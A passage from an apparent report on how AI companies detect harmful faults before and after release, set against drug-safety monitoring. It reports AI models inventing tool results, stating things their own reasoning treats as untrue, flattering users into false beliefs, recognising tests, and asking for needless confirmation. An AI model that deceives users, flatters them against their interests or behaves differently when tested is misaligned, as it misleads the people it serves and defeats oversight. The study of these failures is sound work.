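
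A company can detect an effect of this size only if its system has a very large number of users. With 100 million users split into two equal groups, the company would have enough data in 12 days, if diagnoses came immediately and the company could see them all. With 1 million users, it would need more than three years. If all 100 million users were exposed to the harm, it would cause 10,000 extra late diagnoses a year.

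But the number of users matters only if someone records what happened to them. Suppose the company could link just 1% of its 100 million users to their hospital records. The comparison would again cover 1 million people and take more than three years. It would still take about 160 recorded extra late diagnoses to reveal the problem, but only 1% of cases would be recorded, so the chatbot would cause about 16,000 in total, compared with about 160 if every user's records were linked. The recorded share has the same effect here as the reporting rate did in the earlier formula.

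Vaccine researchers had too few patient records to check quickly for a possible rare side effect of Menactra, a meningitis vaccine approved in 2005. Within 15 months of approval, there were 15 voluntary reports of people developing Guillain-Barré syndrome, an inflammation of the nerves, soon after a dose. Distributors had shipped an estimated 5.7 million doses, but the government's linked database of vaccine and medical records covered only about 100,000 of them, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Challenges for the FDA* (2007). The syndrome's background rate is about 1.5 cases per 100,000 person-years. Over six weeks, researchers would have expected 0.17 cases by coincidence among those 100,000 people, and fewer than two even if the vaccine had raised the rate tenfold. Richard Platt of Harvard Medical School, who gave the example, expected that detecting a signal in the database would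 take several more years unless the extra risk was very great.

The two groups must also be alike. Random assignment, as in an A/B test, ensures this, but it is impossible once everyone has the same model. Without it, the risk of a late diagnosis may differ by far more than 10% between people who ask a chatbot about symptoms and people who don't. Adding users reduces the random error but doesn't remove this difference, so even a very large comparison would give a wrong estimate.

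### Rofecoxib: how early could anyone have known?

The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, raised the risk of heart attacks. It went on sale in May 1999, and more than 80 million people took it before Merck withdrew it in September 2004. Researchers have since gone back to old records to see how early they could have detected the risk. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, include heart attacks and strokes among the common events that voluntary reporting detects poorly.

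A well-known estimate holds that records of 100 million patients would have shown the risk in about three months. It goes back to a 2007 symposium where Platt and Mark McClellan, a former head of the FDA, argued for a national database of that size. According to the Institute of Medicine's account, they suggested that such a database could have given a signal "within a few months". The chart beside the suggestion used data on 7 million people. *The plan to prevent the next Vioxx* (Smith, 2007) reports that McClellan told biotech executives that November that finding the problem "in three or four months instead of five years" would have had a huge impact. Both remarks supported a proposal, and neither reported an analysis of 100 million patients.

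The formula can be used for a rough check. The control groups in Merck's trials had about 1.45 heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years, according to *Tips from Other Journals*, a digest from the American Academy of Family Physicians. If rofecoxib doubled that rate, each group would have needed about 16,000 person-years. (For an increase this large, the 16 in the formula becomes about 24.) Reaching that total in three months would take 65,000 people continuously on the drug, or about 1 in 1,500 of the 100 million, which is believable for a bestseller. If rofecoxib raised the rate by only 18%, it would take about 1.4 million people, which is much less believable so soon after launch.

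Detection took longer with real records. *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007) applied a statistical test designed for repeated checking to old claims data from nine American health plans. The test raised a signal for four of five known drug harms, between 13 and 39 months after monitoring began. It raised none for two harmless drug-event pairings included as a check.

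The nine plans belonged to the network that supplied the 7-million-patient chart. If they covered about as many people, 100 million patients would supply 14 times as much data each month, which would cut the wait to between one and three months if use of the drug were constant. But a new drug starts with no users. If prescriptions build up steadily, total exposure grows with the square of time, and 14 times as many patients shorten the wait only about 3.7-fold, to between three and a half and ten months. A new version of a chatbot can reach every user in a day, so an AI company does not have to wait for use to build up.

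Moslemzadeh and colleagues used British general-practice records and found 3,218 rofecoxib users who had gone on to have a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure. They compared these patients in two ways, and repeated both analyses with the data available one, two, three, four and five years after launch:

- **With other users.** They matched each patient with up to four other rofecoxib users of the same age, sex and medical practice. People currently taking the drug had an 18% higher risk than those who had stopped more than six months before. The difference first became statistically significant after three years.
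- **With themselves.** They checked whether each patient was more likely to have been on the drug in the three months before the event than in earlier three-month periods. This gave an 83% higher risk and a significant result after two years.

Abbasi and colleagues got similar times from Danish registers, a year and a half with a design based on patients' own histories and three and a half years with a conventional one. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* compared seven European databases with the World Health Organization's collection of voluntary reports. The signal appeared four years earlier in the European databases than in the voluntary reports.

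The British figures also show that early warnings can be unreliable. The same records gave an increase of 18% or 83% depending on the method, and adding more patients would not settle which is closer to the truth. When the self-comparison first produced a signal, at two years, it put the risk at almost four times normal, more than double its eventual estimate. Moslemzadeh and colleagues warn that rising prescriptions inflate this method's results, and prescriptions for a successful drug rise in its first years. The method that gives the earliest warning may therefore exaggerate the risk most in that early period.

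How long a harm takes to appear also matters. In the British data, the extra risk was clear only in patients who had taken rofecoxib continuously for more than three months. If that is right, a database of any size would probably have shown little in the first three months of sales. But the timing is disputed. The placebo trial that led to the withdrawal showed extra risk after 18 months of treatment, while the analysis the AAFP summarized found an increase in short trials too.

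McClellan's "five years" runs from launch to withdrawal, so it includes correction time. The first strong evidence came in June 2000, 13 months after launch, when the FDA received the results of a large trial in which 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% on another painkiller, naproxen. The initial explanation was that naproxen protected the heart, which the trial could not rule out because it had no placebo group. The label got a warning in April 2002, and the drug stayed on sale for another two and a half years. By June 2001 the pooled trials already showed a 35% higher risk of a cardiovascular event or death, according to Mount Sinai's *Trial Data Conclude That Cardiovascular Risks Associated with Vioxx Could Have Been Identified Sooner*. By September 2004, after three more years of data, the figure was only slightly higher, at 43%. A perfect database would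 have shortened detection by at most 13 months, and would have shortened the remaining 51 months only if its evidence had also been more convincing than a trial's.

The FDA did get its database, and about a decade after the withdrawal its pilot system held data on 110 million people. But The Scientist reported that the agency had so far used it only to check harms that someone already suspected. A search for unsuspected harms produces false alarms. With a million pairings of drug and illness, and a 1 in 100,000 chance that any one of them produces a false alarm, about ten will do so by luck. A stricter test that allows only about one false alarm in a million comparisons raises the 16 in the formula to about 66, so each group has to be only about four times as large. A company with 100 million recorded users would have enough data for that, but a company with 1 million mostly would not.

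### Why the remaining faults take longer to find

A fault that is ten times rarer takes ten times as long to detect. With 100 million users a day and the same 5% reporting rate, ten reports arrive in about five hours for a fault that harms 1 user in 100,000, in 20 days for 1 in 10 million, and in five and a half years for 1 in a billion. Because users find the common faults first, the faults that remain are the rare ones.

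Each fault harms 200 people by the time of its alarm, because k/r doesn't depend on how rare the fault is. This matters if a system has many rare faults. Suppose a system has ten faults that each harm 1 user in 100,000 a day, and 10,000 faults that each harm 1 in 100 million. Each set harms 10,000 people a day. Reports expose the ten common faults within hours, and fixing them halves the daily harm. The 10,000 rare faults each take about 200 days to collect ten reports, and together they harm 2 million people in that time. Their alarms then all arrive at about the same time.

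*Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* (Chang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument about AI systems that improve by collecting users' errors and patching them. It treats this process as a version of the coupon collector's problem, the puzzle of how many packets a child must buy to complete a set of cards when each packet holds one random card. Suppose a system has M equally common faults and each round of use exposes one at random. When s faults remain, the chance that the next round exposes one of them is s/M, so the average wait is M/s rounds. Adding up the waits gives a total of M × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M) rounds.

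If there are 1,000 faults and every fix works, clearing all the faults takes about 7,500 rounds. The first 500 take about 700 rounds, and the last ten take about 2,900. If a fix works only half the time, these numbers of rounds double. Chang and colleagues call even this optimistic, because real faults are not equally common.

They propose treating each error as a sample of a wider group and fixing the whole group. They cite a driving system involved in a fatal crash with a parked fire engine in 2023 and a potentially fatal one with a parked school bus in 2025. They infer that its maker had patched only the fire engine case, when the underlying fault concerned any public-service vehicle stopped in traffic near pedestrians. In their model, if the 1,000 faults fall into 100 groups of ten, group fixes that work only a tenth of the time need about 5,200 rounds, compared with 15,000 for single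 patches that work half the time. The gain depends on engineers correctly guessing which faults share a cause, and it disappears if every fault is its own group.

The last faults may not be worth finding if they are mild, since a fault that mildly hurts one person in a billion does little harm overall. But if a fault kills people, ten reports is far too many to wait for.

### Where more users help

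| Type of harm | Example | Do more users help? |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden, unusual and reported | Brain clots after the Janssen vaccine | Yes. The alarm comes sooner in proportion, but after the same number of victims |
| Rare fault that users recognize | A chatbot error that strikes 1 user in 10 million | Yes, though engineers may receive more alarms than they can handle |
| Small rise in a common illness | Heart attacks on rofecoxib | Only with a comparison group and recorded outcomes |
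| Slow to appear | Cancer in the daughters of women who took diethylstilbestrol | Not until the latency has passed, and more users mean more victims in the meantime |
| Never recognized by the victim | Bad advice that the user goes on believing | No, if reports are the only source |

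## Catching faults before and during release

A company can look for a fault long before the people it harms report it. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT in 2025, it ran automated evaluations, had experts try the new version by hand, tested it on dangerous subjects and then gave it to a small share of users. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, says such checks produce hundreds of separate signals. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares a sequence of checks to slices of Swiss cheese. If a fault slips through a hole in one slice, the next slice should stop it, provided the holes are in different places.

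### Evaluations

Evaluations put no users at risk, and a company can run thousands of test tasks on every change. Anthropic's engineers advise starting with 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures. That is enough early on, when most changes have large effects, but a mature product needs far more. Suppose a change lowers a model's pass rate from 80% to 77%. The company would have to run about 2,800 tasks on each version (16 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.03²) to detect that fall as reliably as in the medical comparisons described earlier. With 50 tasks, it would reliably detect only a fall of more than 20 points.

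The tests themselves can be faulty. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on a public benchmark called CORE-Bench. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grading had marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer began 96.124991. The score rose to 95% after the company fixed this and several other problems and made the software that ran the model less restrictive.

### Replaying real conversations

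Evaluations cover only situations that someone thought of or that have already gone wrong. OpenAI has developed a method, Deployment Simulation, that uses ordinary conversations instead. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how it works:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
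2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have another model grade every reply for each known kind. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real replies in the same way and compare the result with the forecast.

Medicine has no equivalent to this, because nobody can go back to last year's appointments and give the same patients a new drug instead.

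The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which write out their reasoning before answering. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, of which 11 concerned harmful content, such as hate or the encouragement of delusions, and nine concerned conduct, such as inventing web search results.

Williams and colleagues compared the replay with the test OpenAI already used in launch decisions, a collection of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Both methods covered nine kinds of harmful content over three successive launches, for 27 cases in total. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay correctly forecast whether it would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the older test in seven (54%), close to chance. Three of the older test's six misses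 were on extremist content, where it had found no failures in any model and so could not forecast a change. Across all 27 cases, including smaller changes, the replay was right in 20 and the older test in 16.

The forecasts of actual rates were rougher. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 and the worst by a factor of ten or more. It also compares the replay with a simple baseline, which assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the replay came closer than the baseline on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 would have counted as support for the replay).

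The replay did beat the no-work forecast on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the kinds a company most needs to know about. But the company cannot know before release which kinds those will be, so it can only look at where the replay's forecast differs most from the last model's rate. The first six rows below show the kinds for which the forecast was about double the old rate or more, or about half or less. The last row shows a rise that the replay did not forecast.

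| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Mentioning a test in its reasoning | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Claiming first-hand experience of the physical world | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
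| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging unhealthy emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

Four of the six rates moved as forecast. The other two rose, although the replay had predicted steep falls, so a release team that relied on the forecast would have been wrongly reassured about them.

"Calculator hacking" is when a model uses its web browser tool to do a sum but behaves as though it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues traced most of the error to differences between the replay software and the live service. They estimate that a perfect copy of the live service would have kept the largest error to about 2.5 times, and they have since replaced the part they suspect. The best evidence for the method also comes from calculator hacking. It first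 appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only new kind of misbehaviour the team knew of in ChatGPT during the period, and the automated audit of a replay would have found it before release. However, this is a single success with a fairly common behaviour, and the test was run after the fact.

### What the detection floor means

The audit checks only a sample of replies, so it can miss rare behaviours. After GPT-5.4's release, the team checked about 700,000 real replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They assumed the audit would notice anything that turned up at least ten times. A behaviour has to occur in about 1 in 35,000 replies, an average of 20 per sample, for the team to be confident that the sample contains at least ten examples.

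On a service that produces 100 million replies a day, that floor corresponds to about 3,000 cases a day. The audit would almost certainly find a behaviour that common, but it is much less likely to find rarer ones. A behaviour that occurred 1,000 times a day would appear in the sample about seven times on average, and would reach the required ten in only about one audit in six. Missing it would be harmless if the model were doing sums in a browser, but disastrous if it were giving wrong drug doses.

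Discovering a new kind of misbehaviour is harder than measuring a known one, and OpenAI puts the limit for discovery at about 1 in 200,000 messages, or 500 cases a day on the same service. A larger sample lowers this limit in proportion. To be confident of finding a new behaviour that occurs once in 10 million replies, the company would have to generate and grade about 200 million replies. With a sample of one million, it would have only about a 1 in 10 chance of seeing such a behaviour even once. OpenAI therefore still uses its older tests for rare and severe failures.

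The method cannot catch some faults, however large the sample. The replay left out business customers, outside developers who build on OpenAI's models, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let the company use their data. It generated only one reply per conversation, so it could not show how a bad answer changes what the user does next. It also used questions people had asked the old model, and people may ask a more capable one for different things.

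The list of 20 kinds has no entry for advice that is simply wrong, which is its most important gap for catching honest mistakes. The nearest entry, "fabricated facts", counts only cases where the model's written reasoning indicates that the claim is untrue. If a chatbot reassures someone about a dangerous mole and nothing in its reasoning casts doubt on the answer, the grader has nothing to mark.

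The replay does solve one problem with ordinary evaluations, whose results are a poor guide to real use because models can often recognize a test and may behave differently in one. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use, it labelled about 99–100% of the conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.1% of the replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones.

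Researchers outside the company can make similar but less accurate forecasts from public data. When the team used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, but the forecasts were still informative.

### Limited internal use

Some models now work as agents, which edit files and send messages as well as write replies. Their work is harder to replay because each step depends on files and websites that have since changed, and because a company does not want an unreleased agent to act on live systems. OpenAI has another model imitate the tools' responses, a method it tried on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff. At first, a model acting as judge mistook the imitation for the real session in only 11.6% of comparisons. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitator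 had a copy of the code from the time, records of past tool responses and read-only access to outside services.

The next step is to let staff use the new system in their work. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model in 2026 revealed failures that evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and then restored limited access. Internal use can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, and a company can stop it at once without inconveniencing customers. But staff are few, they know the product unusually well, and they often run a different version from the one the public gets.

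### Staged rollout and A/B tests

An A/B test shows what users do with a new version, such as whether they finish tasks or come back the next day. Anthropic's engineers warn that a clear result can take days or weeks. The test also measures only what the company chose to count. OpenAI's A/B tests of its April 2025 update looked good, but the update made ChatGPT flatter its users.

Since a small service harms as many people before the alarm as a large one, a staged rollout can reduce only the harm done between the alarm and the fix. Suppose a fault harms 1 user in 15,000 each day, users report 5% of cases, ten reports trigger an alarm, and the company then needs a day to withdraw the change:

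| | Released to all 100 million users | Released to 1% of them |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed each day | 6,700 | 67 |
| Time to the alarm | 43 minutes | 3 days |
| People harmed by the alarm | 200 | 200 |
| People harmed during the next day | 6,700 | 67 |
| Total | 6,900 | 270 |

The saving is large, but the company has to hold the change at 1% for three days to get it. If the fault were ten times rarer, the alarm would take a month to go off, and a company that waited only three days would release the fault to everyone. Waiting also delays useful improvements while competitors release theirs.

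### Classifiers on live traffic

After release, a company can run classifiers, programs that read conversations and flag suspected cases of a known kind of misbehaviour. They work at any hour and do not depend on users' complaints, but they raise false alarms. Suppose a fault occurs in 3 of every 100,000 replies, and the classifier catches every case but also flags 1 in 1,000 harmless replies. On 100 million replies a day, it would flag about 3,000 real cases and 100,000 false ones, so only about 3% of its alarms would be correct.

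Companies check conversations in two stages. OpenAI's LASER system uses simple classifiers to choose the conversations most worth examining, and slower reasoning models then evaluate them.

Telling whether a fault is new can be just as hard. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than it changed from one model to the next. Some of that variation may come from adjustments OpenAI made after release. Either way, a rise in the week after a launch may have nothing to do with the launch. Classifiers also score only the text of a reply, not what happened to the user afterwards.

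### Three faults in Claude Code

User reports are the last check, and they can reveal a problem that nobody had listed. An unusually well-documented example from the spring of 2026 comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for reading, writing and running code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces six weeks of complaints to three separate changes.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. On high, the model sometimes took so long that the program appeared to have frozen. Staff had seen a slight loss of intelligence in evaluations of the change and judged it acceptable. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic first made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default. It restored high effort on 7 April, after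 34 days.

The delay came from a disagreement over whether the change was a mistake, not from poor monitoring. The company knew what it had changed, and complaints arrived quickly.

On 26 March, Anthropic shipped a change to Claude Code meant to save money and time when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. The tool was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it clear the reasoning again at every later step of the session. Claude Code lost more and more of its record of why it had made earlier choices, so it became forgetful and repeated itself. The bug also made sessions use up customers' allowances faster, which led to a second, apparently unrelated set of complaints. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April, after 15 days.

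This bug got through reviews by people and by software, tests of individual pieces of code and of the whole product, and use by the company's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, a case that all of these checks missed. Two unrelated experiments then made it harder for Anthropic's engineers to reproduce the bug. One ran only on the company's internal systems. The other, a change in how the tool displayed reasoning, hid the bug in most sessions, even when engineers tested the version that customers had. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

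On 16 April, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. To shorten its output, engineers added an instruction limiting text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words in most cases. They had tested the wording for weeks, and none of their evaluations had shown a drop in performance. By then, other staff were investigating the complaints. They removed instructions line by line, measured each effect on a wider set of evaluations, and found that the length limits lowered performance by 3% on one of them. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

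Evaluations had measured the loss of quality from lower reasoning effort before that change shipped, but they missed the memory bug. They detected the harm from the word limit only after users had prompted a wider investigation. Anthropic had started looking into complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. It credits the diagnosis to people who used the tool's feedback command or posted reproducible examples.

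Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, analysed more than 6,800 of her company's Claude Code sessions. She found that the tool had begun to edit code before studying it, and that cases where it stopped early or asked for needless permission had risen from none in early March to about ten a day. TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'* reports that she linked the decline to a February change that hid the model's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that this change affected only the display, and pointed users to the effort setting. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* says the symptoms she described closely match the three causes that Anthropic later found. Her records were good enough to show that something was wrong, but as an outsider she could not see enough of the system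 to identify the cause.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that Anthropic's early replies implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Anthropic rejects the charge that it was not open with customers.

Anthropic later had its models review the code changes that had introduced the memory bug. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, but the older Opus 4.6 missed it. A check can therefore improve without being redesigned when a better model runs it. However, this was a single bug, and the engineers already knew which changes contained it. They did not say how many false alarms the same reviewer would raise in routine use.

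### Three more faults in 2025

Much the same thing had happened seven months earlier. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) gives Anthropic's account of three faults in the systems that run its models. In that case the models and the product were unchanged, but some requests went to the wrong place or got damaged responses.

- **Misrouted requests.** From 5 August, some requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for a coming version that could handle much longer conversations.
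- **Corrupted text.** From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or errors into code.
- **Dropped words.** Also from 25 August, new code exposed an old bug in the software that prepares programs for Google's AI chips. When a model chose its next word, the likeliest option sometimes vanished from the list.

The misrouting is the best test of how well deployment at scale catches faults. At first it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, almost 300 times the floor in OpenAI's study. Anthropic served millions of users, yet complaints did not spike until 29 August, when a routine change in how the company distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% were misrouted. A misrouted request usually still got an answer, though a worse one, and Claude often recovered from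 isolated mistakes. By the end, about 30% of Claude Code users had had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people repeatedly got worse answers while others saw nothing unusual, and their reports contradicted each other.

In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a problem similar to the dropped words. They removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the root cause, but this exposed a deeper bug that the workaround had been hiding. The same request could succeed once and fail the next time, and the bug's behaviour could change when engineers turned on debugging tools.

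Privacy rules made Anthropic's own telemetry less useful by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not sent in as feedback. The rules protect customers, but they also kept engineers from examples they needed. In *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped isolate the bugs.

| Fault | Introduced | First fix | Days |
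|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Corrupted text | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Dropped words | 25 August 2025 | 4 September | 10 |
| Lower reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Erased reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Word limit | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

Some fixes took longer to reach all users. The routing fix was not fully in place until 18 September, and an older model, Opus 3, kept dropping words until 12 September.

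The median is under two weeks, compared with ten years from launch to first withdrawal for drugs launched after 1960, and ten and a half months for the RotaShield vaccine. That is a real advantage, but these faults were easy in several ways. Anthropic had introduced each one through a change it could undo. Many of the users were programmers, who can see when code fails. The list also contains only faults serious enough for the company to explain in public.

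After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and constant quality checks on its live systems. The programmer Mike Hearn, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), objected that the company was relying on broader evaluations when it seemed to lack simple automatic tests of the faulty code. In 2026, Anthropic could confirm at once that its model servers were sound, which suggests that it had learned from the earlier faults there. The new faults were in the product built on those servers. Anthropic then promised to have more staff use the public version, to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the tool's standing instructions, and to gradually roll out any change that might make the model less capable.

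### Rollback

The best-known evidence for the optimists is the speed of two public rollbacks. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, disabled its chatbot Grok on the social network X 16 hours after a faulty update in July 2025, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering ChatGPT update after three days. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reports that xAI, while dealing with Grok's antisemitic posts, credited "the millions of users on X" with letting it find and correct problems quickly. However, Grok's replies were public, and anyone could see what was wrong with them.

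A rollback takes minutes or hours once a company knows which change to undo. When it doesn't know, it can still act on suspicion, as the vaccine agencies did. Anthropic reversed the August 2025 code change for Sonnet 4 although its engineers had failed to reproduce the dropped words in that model. The precaution was easy to take because the older code still worked. Reversing a change is harder to justify when users depend on the new version, or when every earlier version has the same fault.

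Undoing the change also repairs only the tool. Any defects Claude Code wrote into customers' programs in March and April stayed there after 20 April, and will stay until someone finds them. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, told Forbes that his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, and he warned that inexperienced developers would not notice the flaws before using the code. Nolan reports that Kennedy was glad of Anthropic's explanation but said "a month to get this out is crummy".

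## When users approve of the harm

Programmers complained about Claude Code because they could see their code failing. When a fault pleases the people it harms, they praise the model instead. The usual example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user rather than be accurate.

Having more users does not help a company find errors that users like, and it can make the company surer of the wrong choice. Suppose 80% of the people who rate a chatbot's answers give a thumbs-up, and a more flattering version raises that to 81%. A company would need about 25,600 ratings of each version to detect the difference reliably (16 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.01²). If 1 in 1,000 of its 100 million daily users left a rating, an A/B test on all of them would take about half a day. The test would correctly show that users prefer the new version, but it would not measure whether the advice had got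 worse.

### How a rating shapes the next model

After a model has learned from text, developers refine it with reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, a set of reward signals scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One signal may be whether users like the answer. A company can measure this directly with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, or estimate it with a preference model, a second model that predicts which answers people would choose.

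The same user ratings can measure one version of a model and help to train the next, which removes a safeguard. If flattery earns thumbs-up, training produces more of it, and the more flattering version then passes an A/B test that counts thumbs-up. Anthropic compares safety checks to slices of Swiss cheese, and here training and testing have a hole in the same place. Counting return visits has a similar weakness, because people come back to a chatbot that always takes their side as well as to one that helps them.

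### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI built such a loop in April 2025 when it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the combination probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

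Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, were generally positive, and the small group of users in the A/B test liked the model. The safety evaluations that could block a launch tested mostly for harm done by malicious users. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for the model's behaviour discouraged it, but no evaluation in the release process measured it.

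The only warning came from staff who had spent time talking to the model. Some expert testers were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, but some also said its behaviour felt "slightly off". OpenAI gave more weight to good results from many users than to the vague unease of a few testers.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear, so OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday. The public release had exposed in two days what the A/B test had missed, which supports the optimistic view of deployment at scale. The test probably missed the problem partly because thumbs ratings average everyone's reactions, while a written complaint can come from the few who noticed. But the flattery was extreme, and a milder version might have pleased the same users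 without drawing complaints.

In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later promised to block a launch if testers had a bad impression of the model, even when the A/B tests looked good. That would lower the standard of proof that Brundage had complained about, at least for faults that an experienced tester can notice.

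### Harm in conversations that users liked

A rating can also mislead when nobody has changed the model. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. They were looking for conversations that could leave a person with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that did not reflect the person's own values. They called this disempowerment, and they divided it into three kinds:

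- **Reality distortion:** the conversation could give the user false beliefs. In a severe case, Claude confirms that the government is plotting against the user.
- **Value judgment distortion:** the user hands moral judgments to Claude, for example by asking it to rule on whether a partner is abusive and accepting the verdict.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over decisions that depend on personal values. People asked Claude for complete messages to a lover or a relative and appeared to send them unchanged.

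To protect privacy, the team had models read the conversations. A small model discarded irrelevant ones, such as most coding help, and a larger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its grades fell within one step of a human's. The grades measure potential harm, because the logs rarely show what the user valued or did next.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases a day. Mild cases of each kind occurred in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm, compared with under 1% of those on software. In the reality distortion cases, Claude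 most often agreed emphatically with something the user already suspected, and the user then built on its agreement. Claude seldom invented falsehoods in these cases.

These cases were about 25 times more common than the rarest behaviour that OpenAI's replay audit could reliably find. Anthropic's logs therefore contained plenty of evidence, but no one could count the cases until someone had defined the harm.

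The team measured user approval in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It compared the share of thumbs-up in the risky conversations with the share in all of them, then did the same for the cases in which the harm seemed to have happened, judging by what users wrote.

| Kind of distortion | Severe potential, in the main sample | Approval where potential was moderate or severe | Approval where harm seemed to have happened |
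|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgment | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Action | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

People whose beliefs had been distorted went on approving. They thanked Claude for opening their eyes, and some then ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. People who had sent a message that Claude wrote were more likely to regret it, and wrote things like "it wasn't me". A company can therefore learn from thumbs-down ratings about harms that users come to recognize, but only if they return to the conversation to say so. Users can't recognize the harm of a false belief while they still hold it.

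Some of this contrast comes from the method. The team often identified an action as harmful because the user expressed regret, and people rarely give a thumbs-up to something they regret, while a user who announces a new conviction is likely to be pleased. So the gap in approval is a poor estimate of how people feel about bad advice in general, though it does describe well what a company relying on ratings would see.

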